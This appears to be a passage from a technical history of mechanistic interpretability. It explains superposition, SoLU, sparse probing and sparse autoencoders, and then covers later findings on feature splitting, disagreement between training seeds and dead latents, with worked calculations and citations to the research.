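Elhage's team saw three ways to deal with superposition, which were to train networks without it, to find the feature directions in an ordinary network afterwards, or to combine the two. The first would have kept the neuron as the unit of analysis, and the group had already tried a version of it. Three months before the toy model appeared, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, gives the formula as

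SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest numbers by far the largest shares. If four neurons receive 4, 1, 1 and 1, SoLU outputs about 3.48 for the first and 0.04 for each of the others. If all four receive 2, each outputs 0.5. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost intact, while a feature spread evenly over many neurons loses most of its strength, which should push training towards one feature per neuron.

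In randomised, blinded tests, the new function significantly increased the fraction of neurons that appeared to match a recognisable concept, and performance barely suffered. But *Softmax Linear Units* also reports evidence that the function made some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply. Bricken's team later took the same view. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader warned that many earlier interpretability methods had convinced their inventors but later worked less well than they had seemed to.

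The group then trained models so that few neurons fire at once, in the extreme case only one. Allowing only one active neuron rules out superposition, because the activation vector then always lies along a neuron's axis. According to Bricken and colleagues, Brian Chen produced models whose neurons typically fired alone but were still polysemantic. He then found a small calculation that explains why.

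Imagine a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Its data contain four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together, and each is always followed by its own token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty in that quarter of cases, at a loss of 0. In the other three quarters it can only spread its bets evenly over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3, so the average is

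¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose between, whether the neuron fires or not, and the average loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Before this result, the team had expected that a model could have clean neurons if it performed much worse, and thought that even a poor model of this kind would be valuable for research. The calculation removed that hope by tracing the problem to the training objective. Training rewards a neuron for narrowing down the next token, and a neuron that splits the cases in half does this better than one that picks out a single feature, even if activations are made sparser.

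The choice of loss matters, because under squared error the two arrangements tie, with an error of ¾ · 2/3 = 1/2 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. This may be why an earlier toy result looked more hopeful. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer had trained toy models whose clean and polysemantic versions reached equal loss, and suggested that clean neurons might not increase the loss, at least in some limits. Later work on more realistic tasks indicated that the tie was specific to their task.

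The calculation counts against clean neurons only when features outnumber neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would be zero. Elhage's team had considered mixture-of-experts models, which can have many more neurons because they run only some blocks of them on each input. Still, Bricken's team concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, in which every neuron has a single meaning, and gave up the approach.

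### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The one-neuron model shows that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition only one explanation of it. The features may simply not line up with the neurons, as in Bau's rotated AlexNet layer. Or the calculation may need mixed quantities. A network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and neurons that approximate the two squares will respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who thinks in terms of x and y will see a neuron that fires for either one and may call it polysemantic, although two quantities fit comfortably in two dimensions.

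If a layer's features are merely rotated, some change of axes will give each feature its own axis. If they are in superposition, no change of axes can do this because there are more features than axes. Researchers then need a list with more directions than the layer has axes.

### Looking for superposition in language models

The toy model showed that superposition could happen, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for it in real language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is French, from a network's activations. A sparse probe can use only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron carries the property. If one neuron does badly but a handful together do well, the property is spread across them.

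"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023) searched seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that represent over 100 features of text. In the early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences, and small combinations of them picked out particular phrases, such as "social security". Superposition predicts this pattern, because an unrelated phrase that excites one neuron in the group is unlikely to excite the rest. The weights also suggested superposition in the early layers. Toy models suppress interference with large weights and negative biases, and by this measure the first quarter of the MLP layers seemed to use far more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, however, single neurons appeared to be dedicated to broad contexts such as Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but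 some features gained their own neuron, some split into narrower ones and many stayed as they were.

This was the most direct evidence from trained models so far, and it suggested that single neurons were still sometimes valid units. Gurnee's team acknowledges several limits. They could not show conclusively that any neuron has only one meaning. A probe also finds only the properties that researchers choose to label, and the labels are easy to get wrong. For example, if researchers compare politicians' names with random words, the probe may pick out a neuron that responds to any person. A strict demonstration of superposition would also require counting all the features in a layer, and probing for a hundred chosen properties does not do that.

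The other half of the hypothesis, that features are directions, was also tested. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but a linear probe, which looks for a direction, could not. Editing the represented board also changed the model's moves, so the model evidently used the information. This looked like a counterexample. Olah suggested that the model might represent the board linearly in terms of different features. Neel Nanda, who describes the episode in a comment on the toy model paper, then found them. The model plays both colours, and it records whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. With those labels a linear probe worked, and editing the board along the probe's directions changed the moves.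 This is better support for the hypothesis than most, because the prediction came before the result and went against the evidence of the time. But a failed search for directions can always be explained by the wrong choice of features, so that explanation counts only if someone finds the right ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require researchers to name a feature first. To find directions without naming them, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which expand a layer's activation vector x into a longer list f and then rebuild x from it. In the version that Bricken's team used, the first step, the encoder, is

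f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

and the second, the decoder, is

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_d is that latent's direction in activation space. The terms bₑ and b_d are learned constants. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ, which makes it expensive to use many latents at once. The columns of W_d have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every column, and so escape the penalty without becoming sparser.

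The dictionary has to be larger than the layer. If a layer of 512 neurons represents several thousand features and the dictionary has only 512 latents, some latents would have to combine features, just as the neurons do. But a larger dictionary offers infinitely many ways to rebuild the same vector. For example, the three directions of the equilateral triangle, d₁, d₂ and d₃, add up to zero, so the vector 2d₁ is also equal to 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The latents add up to 2 in the first version and 5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first. This choice rests on the assumption that few features are active at once, and if that were false, the SAE would return a sparse answer that was wrong.

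Bricken's team tried several stronger methods for this problem but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't extract from its own activations. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the model could probably detect whatever the SAE detects. Training the SAE on squared error instead of cross-entropy also avoided the problem in the one-neuron example.

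The first trials gave mixed results. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested the toy model paper's suggestion in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated artificial activations from known features, and a simple sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered directions almost identical to the true ones, contrary to some initial expectations. The results on activations from a small language model were inconclusive, perhaps because the SAEs were too small or had trained too briefly. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the results on artificial data and also described the method as struggling on real models, although an update had shown promise on an extremely small one.

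Logan Smith then found interpretable latents in a six-layer language model, such as one that detects dollar signs in the typesetting language LaTeX. Hoagy Cunningham scored latents from the same model automatically, by having a large language model explain each latent and measuring how well the explanation predicted its activations. Latents scored substantially better than neurons.

### Latents against neurons

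Bricken's team published the most detailed comparison in October 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, collected 8 billion activation vectors from it, and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on these vectors. Most of their analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar. Among the 20 inputs that most excite each neuron, Arabic appears only once across all the neurons. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying this model one neuron at a time would have missed its feature for Arabic.

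They chose that example because it was easy to check. To judge typical latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. His 14-point rubric covered how specific an explanation was and how well it fit both the inputs and the effects on the output. He scored each unit at several levels of activation to avoid overrating neurons that seem interpretable only at their highest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. In a larger test, Anthropic's language model Claude read an explanation of a latent or neuron and guessed which tokens that unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

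The gap is large, but the scores slightly overstate how interpretable the latents are. The human scores come from one person, who was blinded but also an author, and cover only 162 latents and neurons. The team also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired. Interpretable latents might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned, so the team trained an SAE on a transformer whose weights had been randomly shuffled. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others, so training the transformer had evidently added structure. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers. The two results are compatible if people notice differences that the standard measures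 don't capture.

The evidence from the latents' effects is stronger, because the SAE's training uses no information about what the model does with its activations. When the team removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held latents at a high value, the model produced text that matched the latents' interpretations. Similar latents also appeared in a second transformer trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match there was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

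Nanda repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and found that most latents did not correspond to single neurons. About 4% of the latents' directions involved mostly one neuron, another 4% involved between two and ten, and the remaining 92% involved many. After this, researchers who wanted to know what a language model represents had good reason to label latents first.

### How much the toy model contributed

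Elhage's team studied a toy model to understand neurons in larger models. They describe polysemanticity as "a kind of anomalous behavior" that superposition might explain. In the toy model, superposition arose from ordinary training without being designed in. They would have dismissed the hypothesis if it had not.

In practice, the toy model mainly made a dictionary larger than the layer seem necessary. Before it appeared, Arora and colleagues had already used dictionary learning to find more directions than dimensions in word vectors, and other researchers had applied the method to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. The later group looked for fewer directions than the stream has dimensions, a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't expect superposition. Researchers might well have reached learned directions without the toy model, but probably with dictionaries too small to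 separate the features. Bricken's team also calls tests on artificial data crucial to its early progress. The tests showed, for example, that an SAE needs its bias terms.

Experiments on trained models settled questions that the toy models had left open or answered misleadingly. A toy result had suggested that neurons could each represent a single feature without hurting performance, but sparse firing did not produce such neurons in trained models. Related latents also clustered together, unlike the evenly spaced features in the toy model. Only experiments on trained models could show that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, which persuaded researchers to adopt latents.

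Features were still partly a working assumption. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are what a model is really composed of or only a convenient description of it, although they leaned towards thinking they are real because separately trained models had matching features.

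## 2023–2025: features that split as the dictionary grows

If features are real parts of a network, the network has a fixed list of them, and a good enough SAE should find it. An SAE with too few latents would leave some features out or merge them. In a large enough dictionary, every feature would have its own latent, and any extra latents would have nothing to represent. Two SAEs trained separately on the same activations would also find the same features.

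Bricken and colleagues held a cautious version of this belief in 2023. They conjectured that an idealised set of "true features" exists, that dictionary learning would return this set if the dictionary could be unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries return less specific versions of it. Their own experiments already cast doubt on the conjecture.

### One base64 latent, then three

Bricken's team trained SAEs of increasing size on the same transformer, with the same sparsity penalty. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing any data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The team called this feature splitting.

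The three latents together covered roughly what the single one had. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to digits. The team thought this came from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. This seemingly pedantic distinction helps the model predict the next token.

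The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. One token that activated it especially strongly, ICAgICAg, is base64 for six spaces, which suggested that the latent marked base64 strings that encode plain text (ASCII) rather than other data. To check, the team decoded the strings that most strongly activated each of the three latents. Every four base64 characters encode three characters of the original, so decoding from the wrong place produces nonsense. The team therefore picked the stretch of each string that decoded to the most printable characters. Only the top examples for the puzzling latent contained readable text.

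Feature splitting first looked like a success for SAEs, because a larger dictionary revealed a real distinction between kinds of base64 that a smaller one had not separated. Nobody had been looking for that distinction, so a probe for properties chosen in advance would have missed it.

### Latents that looked like faults

Other results looked like bugs at first. Small dictionaries contained many strongly active latents that each fired on a single token, apparently every time it occurred. One fired on " P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". This was puzzling because the model can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without an MLP layer. Larger dictionaries offered an explanation, since they contained many latents for " P", each with its own context and effect on the output, that the small dictionary could not separate.

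The team also found hundreds of latents for the word "the", which they had not expected in a one-layer model. In the 512-latent SAE, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The 16,384-latent SAE had narrower versions, including one for machine learning that boosted "dataset" and "classifier" and one for abstract algebra that boosted "quotient" and "subgroup". From one size to the next, some latents split and others merged, so they didn't form a neat tree.

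A network could represent "the" in a physics text by adding a feature for "the" to a feature for physics, which would take far fewer features than having one for each combination. Bricken's team instead found single latents for such combinations in their SAEs, and saw two possible explanations. The model might add the two features, while the sparsity penalty pushes the SAE to use one latent where two would be more faithful. Or the model might have a separate feature for each combination.

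*Towards Monosemanticity* suggested that the model did, to some extent, have dedicated features for a word in a particular context, such as "the" in physics text. In a one-layer model, the effects of features on the output add up. Separate features for "the" and for physics would therefore raise the probability of every word that follows "the" and every word common in physics, including physics verbs that can't follow "the". A dedicated feature allows a sharper prediction. This is a good argument for a one-layer model, but it is weaker for deeper models, where later layers could combine the two features.

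### From even spacing to clusters

The toy model of superposition had led the team to expect feature directions spread roughly evenly through activation space. But when the team mapped the latents of three dictionaries for a trained transformer together, similar latents had similar directions and formed tight clusters, for example for base64 and for Arabic script.

Bricken's team gave up the idea that features are evenly spaced and suggested two causes for the clusters. Related features may often be active together, and, more importantly in the team's view, they have similar effects. The latents for letters and digits in base64 raise the probability of almost the same next tokens, so they have to push the layer's activations in almost the same direction. The toy model could not have shown this because its features had no comparable shared effects.

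Clusters make features harder to count. In some of the revised theories the team considered, asking for the "correct number of features" is not a well-posed question. In others there is a true number, but using a different one does little harm, because a small dictionary shows the same features at a lower resolution. The team also raised the possibility that some features are continuous surfaces rather than single directions. No finite list of directions would then describe them uniquely, and splitting might continue as the dictionary grows. The 2023 paper contained the main explanations that researchers would later argue about, but no experiment that could distinguish between them.

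### Stitching SAEs together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made the belief in a fixed list testable. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They repeated part of the work on two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

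SAE stitching adds one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent has supplied something the smaller SAE lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, which the reconstruction now includes twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity instead. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For Gemma the best threshold was 0.4, which suggests that the exact cutoff is a matter of convenience.

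Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than usual, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Some of what a large dictionary represents is therefore missing entirely from a small one, which is evidence against treating the small one as just a coarser version.

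Leask's team replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with the corresponding reconstruction latents from the larger one, and fewer latents were then active on a typical input. Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of one latent in the smaller SAE, as expected from feature splitting. But others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which looks like merging.

A made-up example from the paper shows why merging might happen. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active at a time.

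The usual penalty on the sum of activations rewards this. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions b and s of length 1, an SAE with separate latents rebuilds b + s by setting both to 1, at a cost of

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

A merged latent has the direction (b + s)/√2 and must have an activation of √2 to rebuild the same vector, at a cost of

√2 λ ≈ 1.41λ

Merging a colour and a shape into one feature gives an identical reconstruction with a penalty about 30% lower, even though the network itself represents colour and shape separately. Other researchers had predicted this merging from theory and toy models before Leask's team looked for it in language models.

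### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large SAEs merge simpler latents, it should be possible to separate them again. Leask's team did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and about four were active for each direction. It decomposed the direction for "Einstein" into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E, and the direction for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

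To test these decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing, but the wrong options were random latents, which made the task fairly easy. The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o-mini test because it shows that many large-SAE latents are approximately sums of small-SAE latents.

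This decomposition doesn't show which level the network uses. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a good part of "Einstein" is not in the list above. A meta-SAE is also trained to write each direction as a sparse sum of parts, whether or not the network computes such a sum. GPT-2 could well have a dedicated direction for Einstein that is close to the directions for science and Germany because it has similar effects on the output, as in Bricken's clusters. Leask and colleagues left open whether canonical units exist, but concluded that larger SAEs are unlikely to find them and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

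### The same data and a different seed

Even if SAEs of different sizes learn different features, SAEs of the same size could still learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only their random initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

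SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents scored well on an automatic test of their explanations, though shared latents scored higher on average. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Any single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

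The result depended heavily on the type of SAE. The low figures come from TopK SAEs, which drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty from Bricken's formula agreed much more, even when Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs with similar sparsity. This is consistent with the findings of Leask's team, who used the L1 penalty and found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. Agreement also rose with longer training, and fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once.

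The effect of dictionary size is the hardest finding to reconcile with a fixed list of features. If larger SAEs came closer to the true features, they should agree with each other more, but they agreed less. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

### What splitting might mean

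The most favourable interpretation is that the network has both coarse and fine distinctions, and a larger dictionary shows more of the fine ones. The base64 latents fit this well. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the question to measuring a coastline, which gets longer the finer the ruler, and tests whether the count of features ever stops growing. The test used small networks trained on a few logic puzzles, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the layer, but with a very weak penalty it kept rising. So a network can have a fixed list of features, and an SAE can stop near the end of it, at least when the network has 64 neurons and few things to represent. Language has no such known limit, and nobody knows in advance which penalty is suitable.

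A less favourable interpretation is that splitting reflects the SAE more than the network. An SAE can lower its training loss by using one latent instead of two for any pair of features that occur together, such as "blue" and "square". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents gets a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Presumably almost any activation vector lies close to one of the 1,000 directions, so a single latent can represent it with little loss.

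Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a more general result for the L1 objective. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is also active. An "ASCII in base64" latent would be active only when a general "base64" latent is, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. The general latent must either split or stop activating on the special cases (known as absorption). Dorrell also showed that as dictionaries widen, they divide the data into finer categories until each separate direction in the data has its own latent. On this account, splitting is not evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature, because the SAE would split it anyway.

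Dorrell's theory assumes a perfect encoder and leaves out the details of real SAEs, but it can be tested. Real SAEs met his conditions on their training data, and met them less well on data that differed more from it. If the training objective causes splitting, a better objective might reduce it. *C²R*, a 2026 method, adds a penalty when latents with similar directions are active together, and its developers say this reduces splitting without worsening reconstruction.

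A more radical interpretation is that discrete directions are the wrong unit for some of what a network represents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that networks represent things like temperature or the days of the week along curved surfaces. An SAE can represent such a surface with a small group of latents that together span it and are all active everywhere on it, or with latents that each cover only one patch. Bhalla's team found that real SAEs mix the two. An SAE with spare latents can divide the surface into more and smaller patches, and different seeds can settle on different groups or patches that are equally good. This explains both why splitting doesn't end and why seeds disagree. It is less convincing for "the" in physics and "the" in algebra, which don't obviously lie along a curve.

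These interpretations aren't exclusive, and the base64 example shows how hard it is to tell them apart. The network treats digits and letters in base64 differently, since its predictions differ. But it could do so with two separate features, with one base64 feature plus a small correction for digits, or with a continuous range. All of these would lead a large enough SAE to learn one latent for digits and another for letters, so inspecting the latents can't settle which is right, however interpretable they are.

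### Can SAEs agree?

Some researchers replied that the disagreement between seeds had been overstated. Song, Muhamed and colleagues matched the latents of separately trained SAEs and averaged the cosine similarity over all matched pairs (*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026, first circulated in May 2025). The average was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. It was higher for latents that fired more often, at 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

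Song's team found TopK SAEs to be among the most consistent and L1 SAEs to be less so, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Several differences between the studies could have contributed. Song's team measured average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose measured the share of latents with similarity above 0.7. Song's team also trained on the residual stream, used far less data, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. Their score of 0.80 is therefore better evidence of what is achievable than of what researchers usually get.

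Their artificial data are more informative about the fixed list. They generated activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The latents matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but latents from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there are more latents than features, several can closely match the same feature, and each run learns a different selection. So SAEs can disagree even when a true list exists and they have recovered it.

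In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%, and about 38% fell in between. Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

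The same study compared types of SAE on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each.

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

This ranking agrees with Paulo and Belrose's, and it shows that L1 SAEs trade reconstruction accuracy for stability. More training reduced the unstable share of TopK latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Training budget probably still explains part of the disagreement between studies. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2026, reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions learned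 by different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

The unstable latents seldom reappeared individually, but in every run they spanned nearly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had ordinary directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to describe points in a plane with a few directions. The researchers caution that this shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

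They also ran a control on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but the automatic explanation scores could stay high. Agreement between seeds is therefore better evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned than a plausible explanation is. It still doesn't prove that the network uses those particular directions, since SAEs with the same bias could all make the same mistake. Song and colleagues similarly say that consistency can't replace tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

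### Weaker claims for the same unit

Measurements on trained models prompted the change in view. Bricken's team saw latents split when they compared dictionaries of different sizes, whereas the toy model had, if anything, suggested evenly spaced features that a large enough dictionary would separate. The prediction that a sparsity penalty would merge independent features came before the stitching experiments, but the fuller theory that explains splitting came later.

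By the definition used here, splitting and disagreement between seeds are anomalies for the claim that each latent is one of the network's own features. They are much weaker evidence against directions as the basic units. A network could have a definite set of feature directions and still produce both results, as Song's team showed for seeds with artificial data and Dorrell's theory shows for splitting. Only the curved-surface interpretation, if it is right, would make directions the wrong unit.

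Most researchers therefore kept SAE latents as their unit but made weaker claims about them. Barez and colleagues advise presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, reporting how stable they are across seeds, and using interventions to check that they do what their labels suggest. This falls well short of the hope of listing every feature in a model, and treats an SAE more as a description made for a particular purpose. The researchers who drew the stronger conclusion looked for other units, either surfaces in activation space or pieces of the weights, which their proponents say split less.

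## 2023–2025: latents that never fire, rarely fire or fire almost everywhere

Researchers have to compare several SAEs to see that latents split or change from seed to seed. They can find other anomalies in a single SAE by measuring how often each latent fires. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Bricken and colleagues plotted a histogram of the densities of all the latents in a dictionary, using a logarithmic scale because the densities ranged over several powers of ten.

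They had first looked for a single number to measure an SAE's quality, as test loss does for most networks. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the SAE and its data. It failed because an SAE with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than a much sparser one. Inspecting latents by hand was more reliable but slow. From the histogram they could quickly read two figures, the number of latents still firing and the density of the rarest ones, and both roughly matched their impressions of quality.

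The team expected a language model's features to vary in density, with the rare ones harder to find because they seldom appear in the training data. A larger dictionary should therefore include rarer features, and it did. Ideally, every latent that did not represent a feature would be dead, meaning it never fired. Many were, but others fired very occasionally, and in later SAEs some latents fired on a large share of all tokens.

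### Dead latents

A latent fires when its pre-activation, w · (x − b_d) + b, is above zero. If the pre-activation is negative on every input, the ReLU always outputs zero, and small changes to the latent's weights don't change that. The latent therefore gets no gradient and usually stays dead. The sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss makes latents more likely to die, because it lowers every activation and nothing raises the activation of a latent that doesn't yet help the reconstruction. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but a latent that is never among the k largest gets no gradient either.

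In slides from January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge listed the number of dead latents among the substantial differences between SAEs trained on artificial data and SAEs trained on a language model. Tests on artificial data, where the features are known, were therefore a poor guide to how serious the problem would be. Bricken's team found that the number of dead latents was also higher with a high learning rate, small batches or repeated data.

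The team revived dead latents with a method called resampling, which restarted them on inputs where the SAE tended to have a high loss. At four points in training, they listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss. They set the latent's decoder to the direction of that input, and its encoder to the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, so that the revived latent would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others. Resampling worked better than doing nothing or restarting latents at random, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training failed if the team resampled too often.

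Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found a smoother repair at OpenAI. They marked a latent as dead if it had not fired for about 10 million tokens. On each input, they took the part of the activation vector that the SAE had failed to rebuild, e = x − x̂, and made the dead latents with the highest readings (typically 512 of them) try to rebuild that. If ê is their attempt, the loss becomes

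L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents now get a signal on every input, and it pushes them towards whatever the live latents miss. The extra term adds only about 10% to the cost of training. The team also started each latent with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction. Without either measure, up to 90% of latents died in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small. With both, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

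In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The number of live latents still rose with SAE size, from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 12 million. Gao's SAE was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more live latents, about 15 million. The teams used different models and types of SAE, so the repairs may not explain all of the difference.

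Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the size of the sample. A latent with a density of one in 10 million has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, in which case Templeton and colleagues would have counted it as dead. Some of the dead latents in their largest SAE could therefore have been very rare features, though Gao's results suggest that most were dead because of problems in training.

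Researchers arrived at these repairs largely by trial and error. Anthropic's informal notes, *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), describe an earlier method called "ghost grads", which Gao's extra term resembles. A bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The method helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones. Gao's version stayed in use longer, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to a related tool whose latents write to several layers at once.

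### The ultralow-density cluster

Some latents are nearly dead, and a count of dead latents misses them. In one of Bricken's SAEs, the histogram of firing densities had two humps, one near 10⁻⁷ and the other near 10⁻⁵. A latent in the left hump fired about once in 10 million tokens, or about 800 times during training. Almost all of the latents in the right hump seemed interpretable, but almost none in the left hump did. The team named the left hump the ultralow-density cluster and judged it to be an artefact of SAE training, partly because longer training killed more of these latents, as if they were dying slowly. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so latents that fire less often take longer to die.

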